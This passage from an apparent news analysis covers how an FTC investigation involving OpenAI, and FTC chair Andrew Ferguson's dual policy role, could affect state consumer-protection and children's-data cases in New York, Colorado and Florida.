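The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is wary of new rules for another reason. In September he accused the companies of creating panic to get regulations that they could meet but smaller competitors could not. Ferguson also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that all AI companies must immediately report security incidents and fix the causes. He helps make federal AI policy while leading an agency that has to decide whether two of those companies broke the law.

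As of early December, the FTC has not publicly accused either company of a violation, and its investigation does not prevent the states from continuing theirs. An FTC settlement with OpenAI would not bind New York or Colorado, but it could weaken their cases for a court order if it had already fixed the practices they complained about.

A federal lawsuit could restrict the states more directly on children's data. While an FTC lawsuit against a company is pending, COPPA bars states from bringing new COPPA cases against it over the same violations. States could still sue under their own statutes, as Florida has done.

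New York's section 349 protects conduct that complies with applicable FTC rules. The FTC has no general rule on how chatbots should treat their users. If it wrote a lenient one, OpenAI could cite complying with it as a defence to a section 349 claim, even if Congress never passed a preemption law.
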